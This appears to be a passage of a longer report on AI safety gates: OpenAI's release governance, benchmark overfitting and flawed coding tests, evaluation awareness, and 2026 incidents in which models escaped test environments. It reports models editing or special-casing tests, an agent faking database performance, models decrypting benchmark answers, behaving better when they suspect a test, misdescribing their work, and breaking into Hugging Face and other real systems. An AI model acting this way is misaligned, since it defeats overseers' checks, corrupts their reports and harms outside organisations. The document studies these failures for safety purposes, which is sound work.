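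Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, concluded that OpenAI had let its automated evals and A/B tests overrule its testers. That is a fair description, but OpenAI did not override a gate in the strict sense, because testers' concerns did not automatically stop a release. Only the safety evals could formally block one, and they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. A count of overridden eval failures would therefore not have included this release.

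OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a release. It said it would do so even on the basis of staff impressions or when A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to the release process and planned to let volunteers try some models before general release.

These changes address this failure well, but OpenAI did not say how strong a tester's doubts must be to stop a release. People know about this case because the testers turned out to be right. Staff may have had similar doubts about other updates that caused no trouble, and a company that stopped every release over a vague concern would release very little. To learn how much weight testers' doubts deserve, OpenAI would need to record them for every update and compare them with what happened afterwards.

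### Who may overrule a safety finding at OpenAI

OpenAI has a more formal process for the most severe risks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published ten days before the GPT-4o update reached all users, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. It did not track sycophancy. The framework defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model that reaches High can be released only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

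A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and can recommend release, more tests or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, and may reject the recommendation or decide without the group's participation. The framework states that the group can't "filibuster", meaning it can't stop a decision by withholding its advice.

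The same leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who usually serve one-year terms. A safety committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. The chief executive's decision to go ahead with a release stands unless the board reverses it.

Letting one accountable person overrule the advisers can be defended, because the advisers may be wrong and that person can weigh their advice against other evidence. But the same person also has to consider the company's income and competitors, and knows that a delay hurts the company immediately. At the company that Rahman and colleagues studied, a developer who bypassed the scanner could expect a follow-up check by a second scanner. At OpenAI, follow-up falls largely to the board.

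The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. A release under the lowered standard would pass the check, so it would not count as an override.

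OpenAI added to these rules in 2026 without changing who decides. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, requires the company to document why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable. The document must include foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. This is useful because it gives a later reviewer something specific to check. For details of how OpenAI decides on releases, the framework refers readers to the 2025 rules.

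In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that it did so because an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test, and because OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra appeared close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level. Later that month, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its safety documents on training runs.

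These announcements concern monitoring, security and the evidence needed to continue training. They leave the final decision with the chief executive and don't give the advisory group a veto. The April 2025 rules therefore remain the clearest public statement of who can overrule whom, although OpenAI's internal practice may have changed since.

### What an override rate would have to record

Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI keeps a record of the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendations. The company also promises to publish its reasons for releasing major models. Neither of its frameworks commits it to disclosing whether, or how often, the chief executive follows the group's advice.

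Companies that publish an override rate would need to report how many releases failed a check. A company that reports five overrides in 100 releases overrode one failure in ten if 50 releases failed, but every failure if only five did. Companies should also report who made each decision, how serious the finding was, and what they did to reduce the risk instead of fixing the fault.

The record would still omit some important cases. It would leave out checks that nobody ran, and it would include the doubts about GPT-4o only if the company also recorded informal concerns. Constantin reports that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A company could also avoid an override by relaxing its pass mark after seeing the result, so the record would have to include changes to the rules.

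Someone would then have to follow up each override and record whether the predicted harm occurred. Even that evidence could mislead. If each of ten overrides carried an independent one-in-ten chance of serious harm, there would be a 35 percent chance that none of them caused any. The company might mistake that luck for evidence that its advisers were too cautious.

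## How systems come to pass tests without becoming safer

A system can come to pass a check without becoming safer, even if nobody overrides the check. Early checks are especially prone to this because developers run them often and use each result to decide what to change next. Some of the improvement in scores is luck, which a fresh set of tests will reveal. A harder problem is that tests leave out things that matter, and new tests written in the same way leave them out too. AI models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it, and it isn't yet clear how much this distorts results or in which direction.

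Companies have little evidence of a model's safety besides its test scores. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evals someone built.

### Choosing the best of 50 versions

Suppose a developer writes 50 versions of the refund agent's prompt, and every version handles exactly 80 percent of requests correctly. She scores each one on 100 independent tests. Each score has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so some versions will score 76 and others 84 by chance. The best of the 50 will score about 89 on average. If she runs that version on 100 new tests, she should expect it to score 80.

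For k equally good versions with a true pass rate p, each scored on n tests, the best score is on average about

p + z × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where z is the expected largest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.5 for 10 versions and 2.2 for 50. The table shows the average best score when every version's true rate is 80 percent.

| Versions tried | Best score on 100 tests | Best score on 1,000 tests |
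|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 86% | 82% |
| 50 | 89% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 84% |

The same effect weakens a gate. If the pass mark is 90 out of 100, each of these versions has a 0.6 percent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 50 passes is about 25 percent.

Picking the top scorer still makes sense if the versions really differ, but its score is likely to overstate its true rate. If the versions' true rates vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top scorer of 50 will score about 90 and have a true rate of about 82. The developer gains 2 points by choosing it, but would overestimate the gain as 10 points if she relied on the score.

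### When reusing a test set does harm

In that example, the developer only uses the scores to pick a winner. She can go much further wrong if she uses them to build the next version. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme case from machine learning contests, where contestants submit answers to a hidden test set and see their score on a public ranking.

Suppose a contestant who knows nothing about the subject of a test with 100 yes-or-no questions submits 200 sets of random answers. She keeps the sets that score above 50 and, for each question, submits the most common answer among them. This final entry will score about 80 percent on the test and 50 percent on new questions. The best of her 200 random entries would have scored about 64 percent on the test. The final entry scores higher because it combines the small amount of information that each score reveals about the hidden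 answers.

Blum and Hardt's remedy is a ranking that shows a new score only when an entry beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Contestants therefore learn almost nothing from small, lucky gains.

In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a similar method for scientists who keep some data aside to check their findings. The method compares a result on the working data with the same result on the reserved data. If the two roughly agree, the scientist sees only the figure from the working data; otherwise, she sees the reserved figure with random noise added. This lets her check many ideas against the reserved data before it becomes unreliable.

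Reusing a test set has often done less harm in practice than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) examined more than a hundred contests on the website Kaggle. Contestants repeatedly scored their entries on one test set, and the organisers chose the winners by scoring entries once, at the end, on a second set. Scores on the two sets were mostly close, so there was little sign of substantial overfitting to the first.

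One likely reason is that contestants were trying to solve the problem rather than extract the answers. The test sets were also often far larger than the 20 to 50 tasks that Anthropic suggests for a new agent eval. The two sets in a contest usually come from the same source, whereas a company's simulated customers may differ from its real ones. So the contests offer some reassurance about reusing tests many times, but none about whether those tests resemble real use.

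### Programs that repair themselves

Software engineers found a more damaging kind of overfitting in automated program repair. A repair tool takes a program that fails some of its tests and tries changes to the code until it passes them all.

Suppose a program should return the middle value of three numbers, and every test lists the numbers in ascending order. A tool could make the program return whichever number comes second. The program would then pass every test, but for 5, 1, 3 it would return 1 instead of 3.

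In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Edward Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) ran two well-known repair tools on small faulty programs written by students, then checked the patches with a second set of tests that the tools had not seen. The patches passed the tests used to build them, but were unlikely to increase the share of the independent tests that a program passed. When a program already passed most of its tests, a patch was as likely to break something as to fix it.

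Patches were better when the tests given to the tool covered more of the program. Novice programmers in the study also overfitted to the tests, and the tools did no worse than the novices. A tool that keeps trying changes until the tests pass has no mechanism for avoiding this.

### Two coding benchmarks that OpenAI gave up

Coding agents work much like those repair tools, and their best-known benchmarks have had similar trouble. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, a model receives a description of a problem and the code as it stood before anyone fixed it. Tests that the model can't see then check whether its change fixes the problem without breaking anything else.

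OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. One reason, given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), was that many tests were wrong. Engineers examined 138 tasks that an older model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. Some tests required details that were missing from the task description. In one case, the tests required a particular function name, so a correct repair that used any other name failed.

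That comes to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark, not counting any flawed tasks among those nobody examined. A model that solved every task except these 82 would score about 84 percent, and the best published score was already 80.9 percent.

The second reason was that models had been trained on some of the answers. The tasks and their solutions are public, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized this setting from a later version of the software. Such memorization raises a model's score without making it better at programming.

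OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of its tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. If 30 percent are broken, passing every sound task would give a score of only 70 percent, so a model that scores 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

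A benchmark score based on faulty tests is hard to correct because overly strict tests lower it by rejecting good repairs, while weak tests raise it by accepting incomplete ones. In OpenAI's review, human engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the automated review.

Although these benchmarks measure skill rather than safety, OpenAI uses such measurements when deciding how dangerous a model could be and what safeguards it needs. Safety evals can also have the same two faults.

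### Changes that pass the tests but aren't good enough

Even sound tests may check only part of what people want. Four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI models, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, because they accepted only 68 percent of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had adopted.

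Some of the refused changes were badly written, which users might never notice. Others broke a different part of the program or didn't solve the problem. The models were from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each, with no chance to respond to criticism, so current models working with a reviewer would probably do better. The models couldn't see the tests and so hadn't tailored their changes to them, which means the gap between passing the tests and being accepted shows how much the tests didn't measure.

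Models that can see the tests sometimes tailor their work to them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in coding tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. A model could then pass only by violating the instructions, for instance by editing the tests or by writing code that recognises their inputs and returns the expected answers. On one set of altered SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time.

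A programmer who finds that a test contradicts the description might reasonably trust the test. It's harder to defend code that gives a special answer only when it detects the test's inputs. GPT-5 is an old model, so its cheating rate is weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful because it counts cheating without requiring anyone to judge the model's motives.

### A database that stopped storing data

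*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) recounts a clear case that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described at a conference. A coding agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent made it about six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test, but it had stopped storing the data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each one during the benchmark instead of retrieving it.

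*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which Stoica co-wrote, uses this case to separate two ways a test can fall short. The *requirement gap* is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. Nobody had written down that a database must keep whatever its users give it, because that seemed too obvious. The *model gap* is the difference between the conditions a test assumes and the real ones. ("Model" here means a picture of the environment, not an AI model.) The benchmark used predictable values, unlike the data that real users enter.

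Krentsel and colleagues argue that both gaps need repair. Unpredictable test values would have exposed this trick without any new requirement. But a test that used them without restarting the machine would still pass an agent that kept the values in temporary memory and would lose them all in a restart.

The refund agent can fail in both ways. It may perfectly follow a shop policy of refunding customers whose parcels are late, but Krentsel and colleagues point out that the people in charge may not realise they want a person to approve large refunds until an agent has paid its first four-figure one. That would be a requirement gap. The test has a model gap if every simulated customer tells the truth about when the parcel arrived, because an agent that believes everyone will then score well.

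Both gaps existed long before AI agents, but Krentsel and colleagues give two reasons why agents make them more dangerous. An agent can test new versions far faster than a person can, and it learns more about what the test rewards from every error message or score. It may also lack the background knowledge that would lead a human engineer to reject a database that stores nothing. Adding more AI reviewers won't necessarily help, because reviewers working from the same incomplete requirements may miss the same problems.

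The paper also argues that, in general, nobody can prove that either gap is closed. Some narrow, fixed problems are exceptions. For example, the designer of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers can state exactly what it should output and check every possible input. Even then, the proof covers only the arithmetic, and the circuit might still overheat. For an agent that deals with the public, a proof can show at most that it meets the written rules under the assumed conditions.

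In some cases, a wrong assumption about test conditions did harm before any release. An unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face to look for the reference answers to the benchmark it was taking. The test's designers had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude models had got into outside organisations' real systems through a misconfigured test environment. The models had been told that they had no internet access, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

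### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can detect that it is being tested without anyone intending it to, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Conventional software can also detect a test while running, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did during emissions checks, but engineers had programmed the cars to do that. Static analysis doesn't have this problem because a program's text is the same whether or not anyone is scanning it.

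Models sometimes identify a test and use that to find the answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of how well models can find obscure information on the web, and decrypted its answers. In the multi-agent set-up, Anthropic flagged 11 unintended solutions, blocked the leaks and reran those questions. Eight of the answers were still correct, so the score fell only slightly, from 86.81 to 86.57 percent.

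Test awareness matters more in safety evaluations, where a model will look safer than it is if it behaves well only because it suspects a test. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers "I think you're testing me" during an exercise about politics. Similar comments appeared in about 13 percent of transcripts from one automated assessment, according to Fortune (2025), and were most common in strange scenarios. Anthropic still judged the model safe, but treated the result as an urgent reason to make its scenarios more realistic.

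Anthropic now also looks for evaluation awareness that the model doesn't express. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. For that model, 43 percent of audit transcripts reached Anthropic's threshold for evaluation awareness, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

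To produce these figures, an investigator reviews each transcript using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A transcript counts if it scores 6 or more, which means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced something it chose to do. Weaker signs of awareness score lower, so the share of audits in which the model showed any awareness of being tested could be higher than 43 percent. The 43 percent also can't be compared with the 13 percent for Sonnet 4.5, which covered only what the model said.

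cheema's main complaint is that the score doesn't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse. Anthropic's published account of Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of this effect, so a reader can't tell how much to discount the other results. cheema also finds the account unclear about how common the awareness was.

A rough calculation shows why the missing figure matters. Suppose an audit finds misconduct in 2 percent of transcripts, and the model behaved perfectly in the 43 percent where suspicion of a test changed its behavior. If it would otherwise have misbehaved as often in those transcripts as in the rest, its real rate of misconduct would be about 3.5 percent (2 ÷ 0.57), which is moderately worse. The real rate could be much higher if the scenarios it recognized as tests were mainly those most likely to elicit misconduct. If its suspicion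 changed only harmless choices, the real rate would be about 2 percent.

These calculations also depend on Anthropic's measurement being accurate. The company's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

### Does awareness make results look better or worse?

The most direct way to find out whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it's being tested is to give it the same task with and without a sign that it's a test. peralice (2026) tried this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that offers an easy way to cheat. In some runs, the instructions began with the sentence "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

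| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If Fable 5.2 behaved like this generally, an audit that it always recognised as an audit would show only about a fifth of its real rate of cheating. But the experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The added sentence was also much more obvious than anything in a careful eval.

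peralice had first thought that the model's low cheating rate on a wider set of tasks might mean that Anthropic had more or less solved the problem. The few runs that the grader marked as cheating looked like mistakes by the grader, given the model's descriptions of its work. On a closer look, the model had misdescribed its own solutions.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents on long tasks respond to things like a warning or a restriction in safety evals and in similar situations in real use. They found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models making the right decision less often in the evals than in real use.

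In a further experiment, telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. The gap between evals and real use was also largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. For example, a model that meets a warning during a test might decide that the test is about persistence and carry on.

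This may partly explain the difference between the two experiments. The sentence that peralice added both announced a test and described it as measuring behaviour, which is a strong hint about what the testers wanted to see. If this explanation is right, a model's guess about what a test is for matters more than whether it has noticed the test, and a company won't learn much from counting how often it notices.

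A model that does worse in evals than in use produces false alarms, which can lead to alert fatigue. The gap between evals and use can also differ from one model to the next. A new model may score better than its predecessor because it behaves better, or because it is better at guessing what the test is for. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has begun to track the gap directly.

### Hidden and refreshed tests

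The developer who tried 50 prompts can easily correct for simple luck by keeping 100 tests aside, running only the winning prompt on them and reporting that score. The score will usually fall between 72 and 88, and having picked the best of 50 prompts doesn't bias it upward.

The reserved tests stay useful only while their results don't shape the next version. If the winner fails, the developer will look at why, change the prompt and try again. Each retry gives her another chance to pass by luck, as in the earlier example of the gate with 50 tasks. Her chances improve further if she reads the failed tests and fixes those cases one by one. A release check therefore needs new tests after a few failures, or a limit on the number of attempts.

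Krentsel and colleagues recommend that the final evaluation use inputs and evidence not used during development, and Lorica gives similar advice for agents. This is more important when feedback is automatic, because a training process can respond to every score on every test, whereas a developer might read ten failed tests in an afternoon.

Hiding the tests prevents some of the behaviour that *ImpossibleBench* measured, since a model can't edit a test it can't reach or recognise inputs it has never seen. But SWE-bench Verified also hid its tests, and the answers still leaked because they came from public code. A company can avoid that by writing its own tasks and never publishing them, but then outsiders can't check whether the tests are any good. Such checks matter because OpenAI's audits found many faults in public tests.

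Refreshing a test set also takes a lot of work. For the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each task that an automatic filter had flagged. A company that replaces its tests every few months has to repeat this kind of review or risk replacing old tests with faulty ones. It also loses some ability to compare new models with old ones unless it runs the old models on the new tests.

Hidden tests don't help with a requirement that nobody thought of. If the hidden tests for the middle number also list the numbers in ascending order, the faulty repair passes those too. Separating training tests from release tests has the same weakness if one team writes both from the same policy. As the railway experiment suggested, a company would gain more by having different people write the release tests using a different method.

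A company can at least measure how much less reliable its development tests have become. If the agent's score on them rises from 80 to 95 over six months while its score on reserved tests stays at 82, most of the apparent progress is overfitting. The company can compare the scores without letting the developers see which reserved tests the agent failed.

Hiding the tests addresses only part of the problem of evaluation awareness. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests that developers remove descriptions of particular evals and oversight methods from training text. A model that had never read about a test would find it harder to recognise. Cam acknowledges that evidence is lacking and that the case rests heavily on intuition.

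Filtering may not be enough. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a small training run from which researchers had removed every example that showed awareness of a test. The model's awareness still increased during training. However, those examples were for a later stage of training, whereas Cam has in mind a much larger body of text. A model can also infer that it is being tested from an implausible scenario, as Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done, and filtering its training text wouldn't prevent that.

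### Tests taken from live failures

A test based on a real incident avoids some of these weaknesses, because its conditions have occurred in real use and the failure may reveal a requirement that nobody had written down. OpenAI built such tests after its model for long tasks caused trouble inside the company. It reports that when it improved the model's results on these tests, the model also behaved more safely in real use.

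This is the closest thing to direct evidence that a better score on an early test can mean fewer failures later, but it's still weak. The company gives no figures with the claim, and it had also changed the model's training and added monitoring, so the reported improvement can't be attributed to the evals alone.

Krentsel and colleagues recommend that a team first save enough evidence to reproduce such a failure. The team should then work out whether the fault lay in the program, the requirements, the assumed conditions or the test, and correct whichever was wrong. It should then rerun the tests and release the new version gradually. In the database case, a team that only told the agent to store its data would have fixed one program. If the team also added the missing requirement and used unpredictable values, it would catch the next agent that tried the same thing.

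Tests built from failures after deployment, like any other tests, become less informative once developers start working to pass them. A company with 40 recorded failures could use 20 to improve the agent and keep the other 20 for testing before release. If the agent improves on the first 20 but not the second, the developers have probably fixed individual cases rather than the underlying fault. They should divide the failures by cause, because complaints about the same fault could otherwise end up in both groups and make the repair look more general than it is.

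Evidence from real use is also less affected by evaluation awareness, which is one reason OpenAI has begun to predict a new model's behaviour by replaying recent conversations. But real conversations are private, and OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't access them. Outside evaluators usually have to build artificial scenarios, which a model is more likely to recognise as tests. The company has more realistic tests, but it also wants to release the model.

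## Safety checks during model training and before internal use

In 2026, AI developers began adding safety checks during training and before their own staff use a model. They did this mainly because models had broken into other organisations' systems during safety tests, and a check at release comes too late to prevent that. The case for acting earlier is strong, and the companies have disclosed some of the drawbacks. But no developer appears to have published figures showing whether the new checks reduce failures.

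### The case against testing only the final version

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before the public did. In January 2025, METR argued against relying on tests this late in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or the model itself may pursue goals nobody intended.

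Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar case. Some of the worst harm could come from internal deployment, for example if a model started running outside the company's control or corrupted the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to an alert. An evaluator who receives only the finished model can't test these procedures. Evaluation awareness makes the final test even less informative. Apollo carries out evaluations for AI companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the events of 2026 support its claims about internal use and procedures.

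The earlier formula counts only the faults that ship. If a model can do harm before release, the total is

failures during development + failures after release

and a release check can reduce only the second term.

Testing every checkpoint thoroughly would be expensive, so a company has to choose when to test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, suggests testing when a model in training overtakes the best existing models on general benchmarks. It also suggests retesting after a significant change, such as giving the model web search, or after outside advances that could bring out new abilities in the model.

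### Tests that reached real systems

OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July 2026. Several models were taking a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure their full capabilities. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they got past the controls that should have isolated them and compromised parts of the company's research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

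The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found the three incidents described earlier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while preparing files for METR.

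It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. All four happened in misconfigured tests built by one outside partner.

These failures also went unnoticed for months. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that the company did not begin looking until two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The January incident took about seven months to find.

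EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that California has since sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general says were at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their test environments. That number comes from one side of the lawsuit, and it isn't clear how many of these escapes harmed anyone.

The break-ins happened while the companies were still testing the models, and the tests gave the models the opportunity, so a better release test could not have prevented them. Static analysis doesn't carry this risk, but an evaluator who wants to find out how dangerous a model could be has to let it attempt dangerous tasks, often with its safeguards switched off.

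Moving such tests earlier can therefore increase harm. Anthropic's first search found 3 incidents in about 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. A company that ran the same tests in the same environment on ten checkpoints instead of one should expect ten times as many incidents.

The most useful early check for Anthropic would have been to confirm that the test environment was offline before the model started. That would not have been enough in a separate case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the evaluators in that case had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

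Anthropic blames its own incidents partly on poor operational security and partly on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In motivated reasoning, a model reasoned toward the conclusion that suited its task. In one incident, Mythos 5 correctly worked out that its next step would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation.

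Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes about its tests of each model. So its checks had already detected the tendencies, but its training had not removed them. The problem was again the fix rate, and running the same checks sooner would have helped only if the company had responded differently to the results.

### Pausing training

OpenAI's rule that a Critical model needs safeguards during development first affected training in August 2026. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that its Astra model had Critical cyber capabilities, and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

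Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it had also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results. The pause covered the latest models intended for release, and the company used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold while the company gathered evidence from smaller ones.

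Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls the pause the first time OpenAI had halted any part of development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, but its announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cites the incident as one reason the work had become more urgent.

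OpenAI also made a new form of monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, another OpenAI model, and for Astra whenever it uses tools. According to Constantin, automatic classifiers examine the model's internal activity for every token, or small piece of text, that it processes. They are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour.

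It adds roughly 20 percent to the computing required. If the extra work scales evenly, a run that would have needed 1,000 chips needs about 1,200 to finish on time. That is a large increase for a company whose growth depends on computing power, and it gives a competitor a reason to skip it. Companies can also weaken a promise to pause before it takes effect. Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but softened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

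### Safety cases and staged reviews

OpenAI's September proposal to require a safety document before a frontier training run continues would create a more general check. Ideally, the document would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases.

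A list of test scores is not a safety case, because it doesn't explain why those scores are enough. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) offers an example of what the argument might contain. It concerns subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods its developer uses to align or control it. Apollo says a developer should be able to support four claims:

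1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong evals and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion did not produce it.
3. The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, someone would detect it.

The developer would attach evidence to each claim, and a reviewer would look for ways the claim could be wrong. For example, a clean record of internal use supports the third claim only if the monitors were running. They weren't running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, so a reviewer who asked for the monitoring records might have stopped that test before it began.

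Feakins and colleagues define a safety case in terms of a system and its context, both of which keep changing during training. An argument that relies on a model being unable to escape its test environment may no longer hold a month later, when the model has become more capable. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents.

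By November, OpenAI was describing a gate between each stage of a model's life. The table is based on the account in EconoTimes.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What the company checks |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments, with no live internet during training | Whether teams of models can escape, and everything its frontier research models do |
| Use by staff | The internet and company systems | Beforehand, whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors notice unsafe actions |
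| Release | Outside users | Further safety tests, alerts from internal use, and tests by outsiders |

If a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. Staff can also order a halt, which takes effect within 35 seconds. If the control system breaks down, frontier research models stop producing output. Without this rule, a monitor could fail silently while everyone still believed they were protected.

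The 35 seconds start only when the order arrives. If an alert takes up to 30 minutes, as OpenAI intended in August, most of the delay comes from noticing the problem. An agent working at computer speed could do a lot of damage in that time.

The check before staff use is probably the most important of the three, because a model that passes it gains access to the internet and to company systems. But it can't catch every failure. With OpenAI's model for long tasks, staff discovered failures that the evals had missed. Internal deployment therefore helps protect the public by testing the model further, but it also creates risk, so monitoring has to continue after the check.

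These arrangements have caught at least one fault. In September, monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and fixed the error. But containment had failed again within about two months of the Hugging Face break-in. EconoTimes notes that the company does not claim its environments are impossible to breach.

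OpenAI says it has also held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its standards. It accepts that demanding stronger evidence slows releases. Under its published rules, the chief executive still makes the final decision.

### Repairing the training environment

Anthropic's response to its incidents included real-time monitoring, stronger isolation for tests and stricter controls on training, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). The company also renewed its efforts to repair or remove training environments that reward bad behaviour.

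Suppose a model has to fix a program in a training exercise and is rewarded whenever the tests pass. If the model can edit the tests, it may learn to do that instead of fixing the program, which researchers call reward hacking. It may then take similar shortcuts in other work. A developer who corrects the exercise before training avoids the costly retraining described earlier.

Anthropic writes that it is still difficult to reliably find a model's most worrying behaviours before release, and that reward hacking becomes harder to monitor and prevent as models advance. In October, it published another report on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use.

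### Outside evaluators inside the company

A company that writes its own safety case has an interest in the result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends letting independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. They could then examine systems, documents and staff practices as well as the model. The paper also recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear route for raising urgent concerns.

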